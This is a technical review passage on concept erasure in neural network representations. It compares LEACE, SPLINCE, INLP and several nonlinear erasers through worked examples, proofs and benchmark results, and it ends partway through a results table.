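Mean projection, SAL and INLP are all orthogonal projections. Researchers preferred these because they move each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane. But the condition for linear guardedness specifies only what the map must delete, not the line or plane on which the points land. LEACE chooses that line or plane to minimise the mean squared change.

In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate, x₂, has no covariance with the label, so the eraser can leave it unchanged. It has to replace the first coordinate, x₁, with something that is also uncorrelated with the label, and only multiples of x₂ meet that condition. The best multiple is the least-squares prediction of x₁ from x₂, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of x₂, or 0.8.

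LEACE therefore sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − 0.8x₂)², which is 2 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.36. The orthogonal projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is 2. Both remove the mean difference, but the orthogonal projection also removes the part of x₁ that can be reconstructed from x₂.

In more dimensions, LEACE does the same thing in three steps. The numbers below follow the point (3, 1):

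1. Whiten the data. The point moves to (2.12, 0.28), and the mean difference changes from (2, 0) to (1.61, −0.59).
2. Project orthogonally, removing the component along the whitened mean difference. The point moves to (0.35, 0.94).
3. Undo the whitening. The point ends at (0.8, 1).

Each coordinate of the output has to be a weighted sum of the inputs that is uncorrelated with the label and as close as possible to the original coordinate. Whitening turns this into a geometry problem. It gives all inputs variance 1 and removes the correlations between them, so the covariance of two weighted sums is the dot product of their weights. A weighted sum is then uncorrelated with the label when its weights are perpendicular to the cross-covariance, and an orthogonal projection finds the closest solution.

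We can minimize the error in each output coordinate separately, so the same map is best however we weight the errors in different coordinates. *LEACE* proves this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, including the Euclidean one.

For a binary concept, the three steps reduce to one formula. If μ is the overall mean, Σ the total covariance matrix and c the cross-covariance, LEACE computes

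r(x) = x − c × [c·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c]

The numerator in brackets is proportional to the best least-squares probe's score minus the average score. LEACE moves each point along the mean difference until its score equals the average. It therefore uses both the direction between the means and the direction of the classifier's weights, which determines how far each point moves.

The formula also shows where INLP goes wrong. In the example, INLP's first round and LEACE move every point onto the same line, but in different directions. INLP takes the shortest route, perpendicular to the line, with a mean squared change of 0.83, but this leaves the group centres apart. LEACE moves the points horizontally, which brings both centres to the origin.

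An error in Σ doesn't undo the erasure as long as c is right. Moving a point along c changes the subtracted term by the same amount, so the output stays the same. This holds for any positive definite matrix in place of Σ⁻¹. With the identity matrix, the formula becomes mean projection, up to a constant shift. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) relied on this when it stabilised Σ by adding a small constant to its diagonal before erasing a measure of spatial extent. The cross-covariance after erasure was still zero.

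Oblique projections can make vectors longer, which orthogonal projections never do. For example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). *LEACE* reports that applying the method at every layer made the vectors in some language models grow until the computation failed. Mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection fixed this. The mixture still achieves linear guardedness, since any weighted average of two matrices that delete c also deletes c.

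LEACE's smaller edit does less damage to the model's predictions. In the part-of-speech test on LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the prediction error to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE, although both removed the same linear information.

### Edits that are not affine

LEACE makes the smallest edit of any affine map, but other functions can do better. In a later blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derived the smallest edit that any function of the representation can make. Free-form LEACE replaces the linear score with f(x), the probability that an example with representation x has the concept:

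r(x) = x − c × [f(x) − π] / Var(f)

The derivation uses the fact that any function of x has the same covariance with f(x) as with the label, so it is enough to make the output uncorrelated with f(x). The smallest change that does this is to subtract from x its least-squares prediction given f(x), up to an additive constant.

An eraser that also uses each example's label can make an even smaller edit. For a binary concept, it shifts each group so that its mean equals the overall mean. This method can rarely be used on new examples, because they usually have no concept labels. EleutherAI also warns that the method can add nonlinear information about the label to the representation.

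If both groups in the two-dimensional example are Gaussian, the four edits compare as follows.

| Eraser | What it uses | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | Mean difference | 2 |
| LEACE | Means and covariances | 1.36 |
| Free-form LEACE | Exact probability of the concept for each point | 1.17 |
| Label-based shift | Each example's true label | 1 |

The main difficulty with free-form LEACE is estimating f(x), especially in hundreds of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do this if enough data are available, but its published demonstration uses a toy problem with a known formula for f(x). Free-form LEACE also edits representations nonlinearly but, like LEACE, guarantees protection only against linear predictors.

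### Gender in BERT's biographies

In its biographies experiment, *LEACE* erased gender from the single vector that summarises each text in BERT's last layer, then trained new classifiers to recover it. The LEACE method was the only one that reduced their accuracy to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it computes its projection directly from means and covariances instead of searching for it.

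The effect on predicting professions depends on whether the classifier is retrained after the erasure.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased embeddings | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased embeddings, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.867 before the erasure. After the erasure but before refitting, it was 0.392.

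The gap of 0.158 after refitting is consistent with the theorem. Linear guardedness makes the refitted classifier's average score over all women equal to its average over all men, but the gap is measured within one profession, where the averages can still differ.

### What "one projection is enough" assumes

The theorem requires the population means, which an eraser can only estimate from its fitting data.

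The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and a chain of linear classifiers can be nonlinear. *LEACE* notes that a second classifier can recover the erased concept from a multiclass classifier's probabilities, because turning scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step.

The readers must also use the same kind of vectors as the eraser. In the astronomy study, the guarantee applied to the average of the vectors for all parts of an input, but not to the individual vectors.

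The guarantee holds under any convex loss when the concept divides examples into groups, but only under squared error when the concept is continuous, such as spatial extent. It doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, which aren't convex losses. He et al. point out that a linear score can still rank the groups better than chance when their means are equal.

Suppose that 90% of the examples with a concept lie at 1 and the other 10% at −9, while 90% of the examples without it lie at −1 and the other 10% at 9. Both groups average zero, so mean projection removes nothing. A classifier that predicts the concept for every positive number is still right 90% of the time, and using the position as a score gives an AUROC of 0.81. Under a convex loss, using the position doesn't reduce a probe's loss, because large errors on the outliers cancel the improvement on the other examples.

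Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew that outliers could distort mean projection in this way, and proposed an alternative based on the Tukey median, which generalises the ordinary median to many dimensions. It is a point chosen so that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many examples as possible on the smaller side. Deleting the direction between the two groups' Tukey medians guarantees that every linear classifier makes at least a certain number of errors.

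That minimum is very small, however. With 7,500 words per group in 300 dimensions, the guarantee is 25 errors out of 15,000 words, and for some datasets of this size, provably no single projection can force more. One projection therefore isn't always enough to make every linear classifier inaccurate. It was enough for the real word vectors, where accuracy fell to 50.6%. That test used mean projection because Tukey medians take a lot of computation in so many dimensions.

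The last assumption is that the concept has low rank, meaning that its cross-covariance spans only a few directions. A binary label always satisfies this, but a concept that consists of many numbers may not. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical auditing. Doctors often summarise raw data before making a decision, for instance by reducing an X-ray of the heart's arteries to an outline of the vessels. The researchers wanted to know what else a model finds in the raw image, so they looked for a way to remove from the image's representation what it shares with the summary's representation. For LEACE, the concept to erase is the entire representation of the summary.

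In the example, the image's representation has four independent coordinates. The summary contains an exact copy of the first, a noisy copy of the second (correlation 0.7), and noisy copies of the other two (correlation 0.3 each). The cross-covariance therefore spans all four directions, and only the zero matrix sends all of them to zero. Exact LEACE deletes the whole representation, even though the summary explains only 9% of the variance in each of the last two coordinates.

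Estimation makes this problem more common. When two coordinates have no true covariance, a finite sample will still almost always give a small nonzero estimate. A concept with at least as many independent components as the representation has dimensions will therefore usually appear to have full rank.

Tello Ayala and colleagues respond with Shared Canonical Component Removal, which whitens both representations and deletes only the directions whose correlation with the summary reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, it deletes the first two coordinates of the example and keeps the last two. In a version with trained image models, linear probes could explain only 5% of the variance in the second factor after removal, but 71% and 64% in the two factors that the researchers wanted to keep. However, the concept is no longer linearly guarded. In the four-coordinate example,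 the two remaining coordinates still predict 9% of the variance in their noisy copies.

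## The case for protecting the task while erasing the concept

LEACE changes a representation as little as possible on average, but it counts changes in every direction equally, whether or not the task depends on that direction. When the concept and the task are associated, as chest tubes and collapsed lungs are in the hospital data, deleting the mean difference also makes the task harder to predict. Some researchers therefore fit an eraser with both task and concept labels, so they can specify what the edit must keep.

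### How a concept probe comes to use task features

A criticism of INLP added support for protecting the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that a probe trained to predict a concept also uses features that merely correlate with it. They proved that this can happen even when those features don't make the probe more accurate.

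Their proof separates the features that change when someone changes the concept in the input from the features that belong to the task. It then assumes conditions that should favour a probe that uses only the concept's own features:

- The concept features and the task features occupy separate coordinates, and the network that computes them stays fixed.
- A linear classifier that uses only the concept features separates the two concept groups perfectly.
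- Training maximises the probe's margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. On separable data, logistic regression approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.
- Among the examples nearest to that classifier's boundary, the task features alone would also separate the concept groups.

Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the task features. The last condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because the concept and the task need to be correlated only in the few examples nearest the boundary.

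Four points show the effect. Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept and the second carries the task. The examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies them correctly, but every point lies 1.41 from its boundary, so training produces this second probe.

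INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which replaces each point's second coordinate with half the difference between its task value and its concept value. Before the projection, a task classifier that used only the second coordinate ignored the concept, but now it depends on the concept as much as on the task. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole representation to zero. If the first probe uses only task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched.

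### Tests on classifiers that ignored the concept

Real networks may not meet the conditions of the proof, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so that the concept could not help. They then kept the classifiers fixed and applied INLP to the representations. INLP has nothing to correct in such classifiers, so it should leave their accuracy unchanged.

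| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "no" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

The first three datasets used RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, and the last used sums of GloVe word vectors. The researchers also varied the share of examples in which the two labels match, starting from 50%, where the labels are not associated.

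On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the task classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of association above 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% at those levels. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even when the labels were not associated, and it fell sooner when the association was stronger.

Users of INLP can stop before task accuracy collapses, but this doesn't necessarily help. In Synthetic-Text, the concept is sentence length, so a classifier's reliance on it can be measured by changing the length and seeing how much the predicted probability moves. When the task and concept labels matched in 80% of examples, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began, so stopping there would have left the classifier more reliant on the concept.

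These results also count against amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after erasure as evidence that a classifier relied on the erased concept. The accuracy of these classifiers dropped even though they had never used the concept.

The experiments kept the task classifier fixed, which makes any change to the representation more harmful. But INLP can also reduce task performance when researchers retrain the classifier, as it did in the tweet experiment from *Null It Out*. In an online forum comment, *Null It Out*'s first author, Ravfogel, agreed that constructions like those in the proof exist but maintained that the methods work in practice.

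### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues also proposed measuring how much a task classifier relies on the concept, using examples where the usual association fails. If contradictions usually contain negation words, these minority examples are the contradictions without negation words and the other sentence pairs with them. A classifier that relies on negation gets many of these examples wrong.

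The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − (accuracy of f on the minority examples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority examples)|

The clean classifier is again trained on examples that share a single concept value. If it gets 80% of the minority examples right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On Synthetic-Text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the concept directly.

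A classifier can score high without relying on the concept, because one that can no longer do the task also does badly on minority examples. Random guessing gets 50% of them right, which gives a score of 0.375 in this example. The score is therefore most informative alongside accuracy on the majority examples, which stays high if the classifier relies on the concept but falls if it can no longer do the task.

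The researchers used the score to test adversarial removal, which trains a network together with a concept probe and rewards the network when the probe fails. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. When they applied it to a clean MultiNLI classifier, the classifier's score rose after a few rounds of training.

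On MultiNLI, the concept probe's accuracy after adversarial training also stayed above 50%, and it was higher when more examples had matching task and concept labels. This would happen even if training removed the concept's own features perfectly. If the labels match in 80% of examples, a probe that predicts the task label perfectly also predicts the concept label with 80% accuracy.

### What mean-based erasers escape

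Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any method based on a probing classifier would fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE find the direction they delete without a probing classifier, so they avoid the part of the problem that comes from the margin. In the four-point example, the group means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference lies entirely along the concept coordinate. Deleting that direction leaves the task coordinate intact.

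However, the mean difference depends on how often the concept and the task occur together. Suppose that 80% of the examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and 20% at (3, −1), and that the examples without it follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. The group means are now (1.4, 0.6) and (−1.4, −0.6), so the mean difference tilts 23 degrees towards the task. Every affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness must delete this tilted direction.

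Researchers disagree about what erasure means. Kumar and colleagues want to remove the features that the concept causes and leave the task features alone, even if those features still predict the concept through correlation. Linear guardedness requires that no linear predictor can use that correlation either, so an eraser must remove any difference in the average task features between concept groups. This requirement leaves open where the erased vectors should land, and that choice affects how the remaining task information appears in them.

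### How SPLINCE protects the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, make that choice with the task in mind. Their method, SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation), is an oblique projection that has to meet two conditions:

1. Its kernel contains the cross-covariance between the representation and the concept label. This gives linear guardedness.
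2. Its range contains the cross-covariance between the representation and the task label. A projection leaves every vector in its range unchanged, so the erased representation has the same covariance with the task label as the original.

Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change to the representations, and this solution is provably unique. For a binary task, the second condition leaves the difference between the two task groups' average representations unchanged.

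The solution for a binary concept and a binary task resembles the formula for LEACE. Let c be the cross-covariance with the concept and t the cross-covariance with the task. LEACE moves each point along c, by a distance that depends on the concept probe's score. If that score covaries with the task label, the movement changes the task covariance. SPLINCE also moves each point along c, but it uses a different score:

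r(x) = x − c × [v·(x − μ)], with v·c = 1 and v·t = 0

After this edit, the covariance with the concept is c − c(v·c), which is zero. The covariance with the task is t − c(v·t), which is still t. The mean squared change is the squared length of c times the variance of v·x, so the best v is the one whose score varies least. Solving for it gives

v proportional to Σ⁻¹(c − kt), with k = (c·Σ⁻¹t) / (t·Σ⁻¹t)

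where Σ is again the total covariance matrix. The vector Σ⁻¹c contains the weights of the best least-squares probe for the concept, and Σ⁻¹t those of the best one for the task. SPLINCE thus subtracts just enough of the task probe from the concept probe to make the resulting score uncorrelated with the task label. If the two probes' scores are already uncorrelated, k is zero and SPLINCE is the same as LEACE.

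### What protection costs in the two-dimensional example

Suppose the covariance with the task label is (0.5, 0.25) in the two-dimensional example. Both output coordinates can still depend only on x₂. Since x₂ has a covariance of 0.25 with the task label, the first output coordinate must be 2x₂ to keep its covariance of 0.5. SPLINCE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − 2x₂)², which is 2 − 3.2 + 4 = 2.8.

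| Eraser | Output | Covariance with the task | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 0.25) | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | (0.2, 0.25) | 1.36 |
| SPLINCE | (2x₂, x₂) | (0.5, 0.25) | 2.8 |

Now suppose that the task covariance is (0.5, 0.05), which is closer to the horizontal direction. The second coordinate contains much less information about the task, so SPLINCE has to multiply it by ten to preserve the first coordinate's task covariance of 0.5. The map becomes (10x₂, x₂), and the mean squared change is 2 − 16 + 100 = 86. The point (3, 1) moves to (10, 1), and the point (3, −1) moves to (−10, −1).

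As the second number in the task covariance approaches zero, the multiplier and the change grow without bound. When that number reaches zero, the task and the concept have the same direction. A projection would then have to delete a vector and leave it unchanged, so no solution exists. With more than two classes, the same problem arises if the span of the concept's covariance vectors and the span of the task's share any direction.

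*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* defines a measure of interference between a concept and a task that can be used to calculate SPLINCE's mean squared change in advance. Interference is the share of a task probe's improvement over the best constant guess that is lost when LEACE erases the concept. With the task covariance (0.5, 0.25), a least-squares probe lowers the squared error by 0.129 before erasure and by 0.0625 afterwards, so 49% of the improvement survives. For a binary concept and task, SPLINCE's mean squared change equals LEACE's divided by the surviving share, which here is 1.36 / 0.486 = 2.8. In the second case, only 1.6% survives, and SPLINCE's mean squared change is 86.

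To reduce the interference before erasure, the same work also trains a transformation that separates the concept from the task in the representation, then applies existing erasers to the result. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, while a similar amount of the concept remained recoverable. An invertible linear transformation cannot change the share of task information that survives LEACE, so any improvement in that share must come from a transformation that is nonlinear or discards information.

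### Erasers with the same kernel

All three erasers in the table produce vectors that depend only on x₂. They stretch x₂ by different amounts, but it can be recovered from any of the outputs. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections have the same kernel, an unregularised linear classifier retrained on either erased representation makes the same predictions.

Suppose P and Q are projections with the same kernel. Applying Q to x changes it by a vector in that kernel, which P sends to zero, so PQx = Px. Any linear score computed from Px is therefore also a linear function of Qx, and the same holds in reverse. Because a linear classifier can compute exactly the same scores from either representation, training without a penalty on the weights selects the same best score.

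Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same kernel for a binary concept, so protecting the task covariance with SPLINCE doesn't help users who will retrain an unregularised linear classifier. The projection's range matters only if something prevents the classifier from fully adapting to the erased vectors.

Regularisation is one such case. It penalises large weights, and a classifier needs smaller weights when the task information takes up more of the vector. Suppose a least-squares classifier for the first task is trained with a penalty equal to the squared length of its weight vector. Without the penalty, its score would be 0.25x₂ after any of the three erasures. With it, the score is 0.125x₂ after the orthogonal projection, 0.155x₂ after LEACE and 0.208x₂ after SPLINCE. A smaller penalty would have a similar effect in this example. With more dimensions, however, the penalty shrinks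 some directions more than others, so the choice of range can also change how a classifier ranks the examples.

The choice also matters for a frozen classifier, which was trained on the original vectors and cannot adapt. For the second task, with covariance (0.5, 0.05), the best least-squares classifier gives the score 0.34x₁ − 0.22x₂. The orthogonal projection changes this to −0.22x₂, which has the wrong sign because x₂ rises with the task label. LEACE changes it to 0.05x₂, which has the right sign and is the best score available after erasure. SPLINCE changes it to 3.16x₂, which also has the right sign but is 63 times as large as the best score.

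LEACE gives the best score here because its least-squares prediction of each coordinate also gives the least-squares prediction of the classifier's score. A frozen least-squares classifier therefore has the same scores it would have after refitting, provided the data's means and covariances stay the same.

SPLINCE keeps the difference between the two task groups' average representations unchanged, so every fixed linear classifier, however it was trained, keeps the same gap between its average scores for the two groups. This is an advantage when a frozen layer was trained on other data or for many purposes at once, since its weights are then unlikely to be the least-squares solution for the task. But the guarantee covers only the average scores. If SPLINCE stretches the vectors a lot, the scores within each group can spread out much further, and more of them may fall on the wrong side of a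 fixed threshold.

### Tests of SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on benchmarks including the biographies from the earlier experiments and Winobias, a set of sentences that each mention two people by occupation and use a pronoun such as "he" or "she" for one of them. A biased model tends to match the pronoun to the person whose occupation fits the gender stereotype. They report that SPLINCE did better than the methods they compared it with, removing the protected attribute with little damage to the main task.

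Because LEACE and SPLINCE have the same kernel, their theorem implies that any advantage of SPLINCE with a linear classifier on the erased vectors must come from regularisation or frozen weights, not from preserving task information that LEACE destroys. The researchers also tested erasure at earlier layers, where the rest of the network processes the edited vectors nonlinearly. Neither the theorem nor the guarantee that the gap between the task groups' average scores stays the same applies there.

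### What the protected covariance contains

When the concept and the task are associated, part of the task covariance comes from the concept. Suppose both labels in the two-dimensional example are balanced and match in 80% of cases. The distance between the concept groups then contributes (0.3, 0) to the task covariance of (0.5, 0.25), and differences between the task groups within each concept group contribute the remaining (0.2, 0.25).

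In this case, LEACE happens to keep exactly the second part. SPLINCE restores the missing 0.3 by stretching x₂, which carries its own information about the task. The stretching doesn't make the concept linearly detectable again, because x₂ has the same average in both concept groups. But it distorts x₂ to preserve a number that was partly due to the concept. SPLINCE also allows the concept groups to differ among examples with the same task label, which is the problem that Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) addresses.

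SPLINCE protects only the tasks for which its users have labels. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models such as CLIP, which encode images and text as vectors in a shared space. It finds that projecting out one concept can strengthen the model's biased shortcuts for concepts nobody had considered. Since users cannot list every bias in advance, the paper proposes rotating the embeddings instead of projecting them.

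## The case that linear erasure leaves the concept in place

LEACE and SPLINCE both give the concept groups the same average representation. Any other difference between the groups can remain, and a nonlinear classifier can use it. Several research teams have therefore built erasers designed to work against nonlinear classifiers too.

### Equal means with different spread

In the two-dimensional example, LEACE happens to remove the concept completely. If the groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, they differ only in their averages, so matching the averages makes them identical.

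Now suppose the second coordinate still averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 3 among examples with the concept and 1 among the rest. The mean difference is still horizontal, so an affine eraser still has to delete that direction, and its output depends only on x₂. The concept is linearly guarded, but examples with x₂ far above or below zero are more likely to have it. If both groups are Gaussian, guessing "concept" whenever |x₂| exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time.

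Small differences in spread add up over many coordinates. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.2 in one group and 1 in the other, the best classifier using only that coordinate is right 54% of the time. With 100 such independent coordinates, a classifier that uses the squared length of the vector is right about 90% of the time, even though each coordinate has the same average in both groups.

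If x₂² were added as an extra coordinate, a linear classifier could use it to predict the group, because its average is 9 in one group and 1 in the other. Nonlinear classifiers in effect build such features themselves, and several nonlinear erasers try to equalise the averages of those features as well.

### Gender in word vectors after erasure

Gonen and Goldberg gave early evidence in 2019. They took word vectors that others had already debiased, some with the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and trained new classifiers to predict each word's original gender bias from the edited vectors. They concluded that debiasing had hidden the bias without removing it.

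This result doesn't by itself show that gender is encoded nonlinearly, though researchers often cite it as evidence of that. The 2016 method deletes a direction chosen by hand, and deleting it need not make the group averages equal. A linear classifier could therefore also recover gender, as one did in the experiments in *Null It Out*.

Erasers that defeat linear classifiers provide better evidence. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) applied four erasers to GloVe word vectors. They then trained two new gender classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear version that compares words by their distance from one another.

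| Eraser | Accuracy of linear classifier | Accuracy of nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

The last two erasers are nonlinear, but only IGBP, which Iskander and colleagues introduced, made much difference to the nonlinear classifier.

### How a multiclass classifier can reveal a guarded concept

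A linear classifier is sometimes enough to bring an erased concept back. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers the common procedure of erasing a concept and then training a linear classifier for some task on the erased vectors, in the hope that its predictions will not reveal the concept.

For a yes/no task, the paper proves under certain assumptions that if no linear classifier can predict the concept from the erased vectors, the task classifier's answers can't reveal it either. The task classifier answers "yes" on one side of a boundary and "no" on the other. Someone who guesses the concept from that answer can only copy it, reverse it or ignore it, and a single linear classifier could make the same guesses directly from the erased vectors.

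The proof of the theorem for yes/no tasks restricts classifiers to two levels of confidence, so its measure of success is close to accuracy, which linear guardedness doesn't limit. Suppose four clusters have equal size, with the concept present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have a mean of zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a task classifier that answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 does so only for the cluster at (1, 1), so every "yes" reveals that the concept is present. The theorem therefore doesn't cover everything that LEACE produces.

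With four task classes, the predictions can reveal the concept completely. Ravfogel and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts which quadrant a point is in. Its weights for the four classes are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α sets the classifier's confidence. At the point (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With α = 3, the correct quadrant gets a probability of 99.5%. A second linear classifier can recover the concept by adding the probabilities of the first and third quadrants.

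Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for data in which linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. For such data, some multiclass classifier's predictions reveal the concept almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't imply that a classifier trained for a real task will learn those regions. It still refutes the earlier argument that a language model's final layer cannot recover an erased concept because the layer is linear, since the softmax that follows the layer is nonlinear. Later processing can't add information about the concept, but it can make existing information usable by a linear classifier.

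### Erasing in the feature space of a kernel

Linear classifiers can use x₂² once it is a coordinate, so one remedy is to add many such features and erase the concept from all of them. A kernel makes this practical because it is a function that computes the dot product of two examples' features without listing them. For vectors with two coordinates, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features, including squares and products, while the Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many.

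*Kernelized Concept Erasure* applies R-LACE's game between a classifier and a projection in this feature space. An exact solution takes too long for more than a few hundred examples, so the method approximates the space with 1,024 features and removes one direction from the approximation. Since most applications need ordinary vectors, it then trains a neural network to turn each original vector into one whose features match those left after the removal.

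On GloVe vectors, kernel-based erasure of gender worked only against classifiers that used the same kernel with the same settings. Their accuracy at predicting gender averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. A classifier that used a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%, regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

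The researchers had hoped to find one kernel whose features contained all the information about gender. But an eraser that equalises the averages of x₂ and x₂² can leave a difference in the average of x₂⁴, and another kernel may use that feature. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that even within a single kernel's feature space, the method stops only linear classifiers, so an attacker can still look for nonlinear patterns there.

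### Moving points to a probe's boundary

Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP) replaces INLP's linear probe with a small neural network. Let f(x) be the network's score for the concept, with zero meaning a 50% probability. The gradient ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest. IGBP moves each representation to

x − f(x) ∇f / ‖∇f‖²

and then trains a new network on the moved points and repeats. If the probe is linear, this step lands exactly on its boundary and the method is INLP. For a curved boundary, the formula treats the score as a straight line near each point and moves to where that line reaches zero.

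In the example with unequal spreads, the best probe's boundary is at x₂ = 1.57. The step moves a point at x₂ = 3 to 1.91, but it moves a point at 0.1 to 12.4. The probe's score barely changes near x₂ = 0, so a linear approximation there reaches a score of zero only very far away. The example is artificial, but it shows how following a nonlinear probe can move a vector far from the data.

On the word vectors, IGBP's protection partly carried over to a nonlinear classifier of a different type from the networks that guided the erasure. But that classifier still predicted gender with accuracy well above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

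### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the groups directly instead of training one probe after another. They search for an orthogonal projection after which the groups have the same distribution. They measure the remaining difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the two groups' average features under a Gaussian kernel. With infinitely many features, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.

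Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, edits linearly but aims to stop nonlinear attackers. A projection can only delete directions, so it has to delete x₂ altogether instead of shrinking the wider group's x₂ to match the other group's. Users choose how many dimensions to keep, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say no choice is best for every purpose. They also offer a version that applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because a small discrepancy doesn't ensure that the averages match exactly.

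Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, changes the vectors with neural networks instead. It relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which considers smooth functions of the representation and of the concept label, and adds up the squares of their covariances. With suitable kernels, the total is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

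1. Train a network that lowers this measure for the concept but keeps it high for the original representation, the previous round's representation and, if available, the task label.
2. Find functions of the network's output that vary with the information to be kept but have no covariance with the concept under the chosen kernel. Use their values as the coordinates for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator with several nonlinear attackers and reported results for the most accurate one. On BERT vectors, without using task labels, the best rival method left that attacker's accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above the baseline of always guessing the most common label, depending on the dataset. Obliviator reduced it to about that baseline.

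When Obliviator removed gender from biographies with the help of profession labels, profession accuracy fell only slightly for vectors from DeepSeek-LLM 7B, a 2024 language model, but considerably more for vectors from BERT. The researchers conclude that the loss partly reflects how a model learned to encode gender and profession, and isn't necessarily inherent in the link between them.

### Staying close to natural representations

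Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, argue that nonlinear erasers do unnecessary damage when they move vectors to places where natural inputs never put them. Their hypothesis is that representations of natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer than d dimensions, called a manifold, and that edits along it preserve other concepts better. MANCE follows a probe's gradient, as IGBP does, but restricts each move:

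1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute its gradient at each representation. Train a new network every eight rounds.
2. Find each representation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited ones, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary most.
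4. Reduce the representation's component along the result, but move it no further than a fixed fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

A variant, MANCE++, begins by applying LEACE and then a second projection that deletes the directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. In the example with unequal spreads, that projection would delete x₂.

The tests covered 119 settings. In 39 of them, the researchers took vectors from the middle layer of each of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and erased one of three concepts: sycophancy, gender or the safety of a response. The other 80 used celebrity photographs, with 40 facial attributes to erase and two sets of attributes to preserve for each.

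Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained two-layer network at predicting the concept, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Damage is the loss of accuracy on a concept that should survive, such as profession when gender is erased. For each method, the researchers looked for the edit with the least leakage among those that kept damage within a limit. The table gives the results for language models in percentage points.

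| Eraser | Leakage, damage at most 1 | Leakage, damage at most 3 | Settings at chance, damage at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
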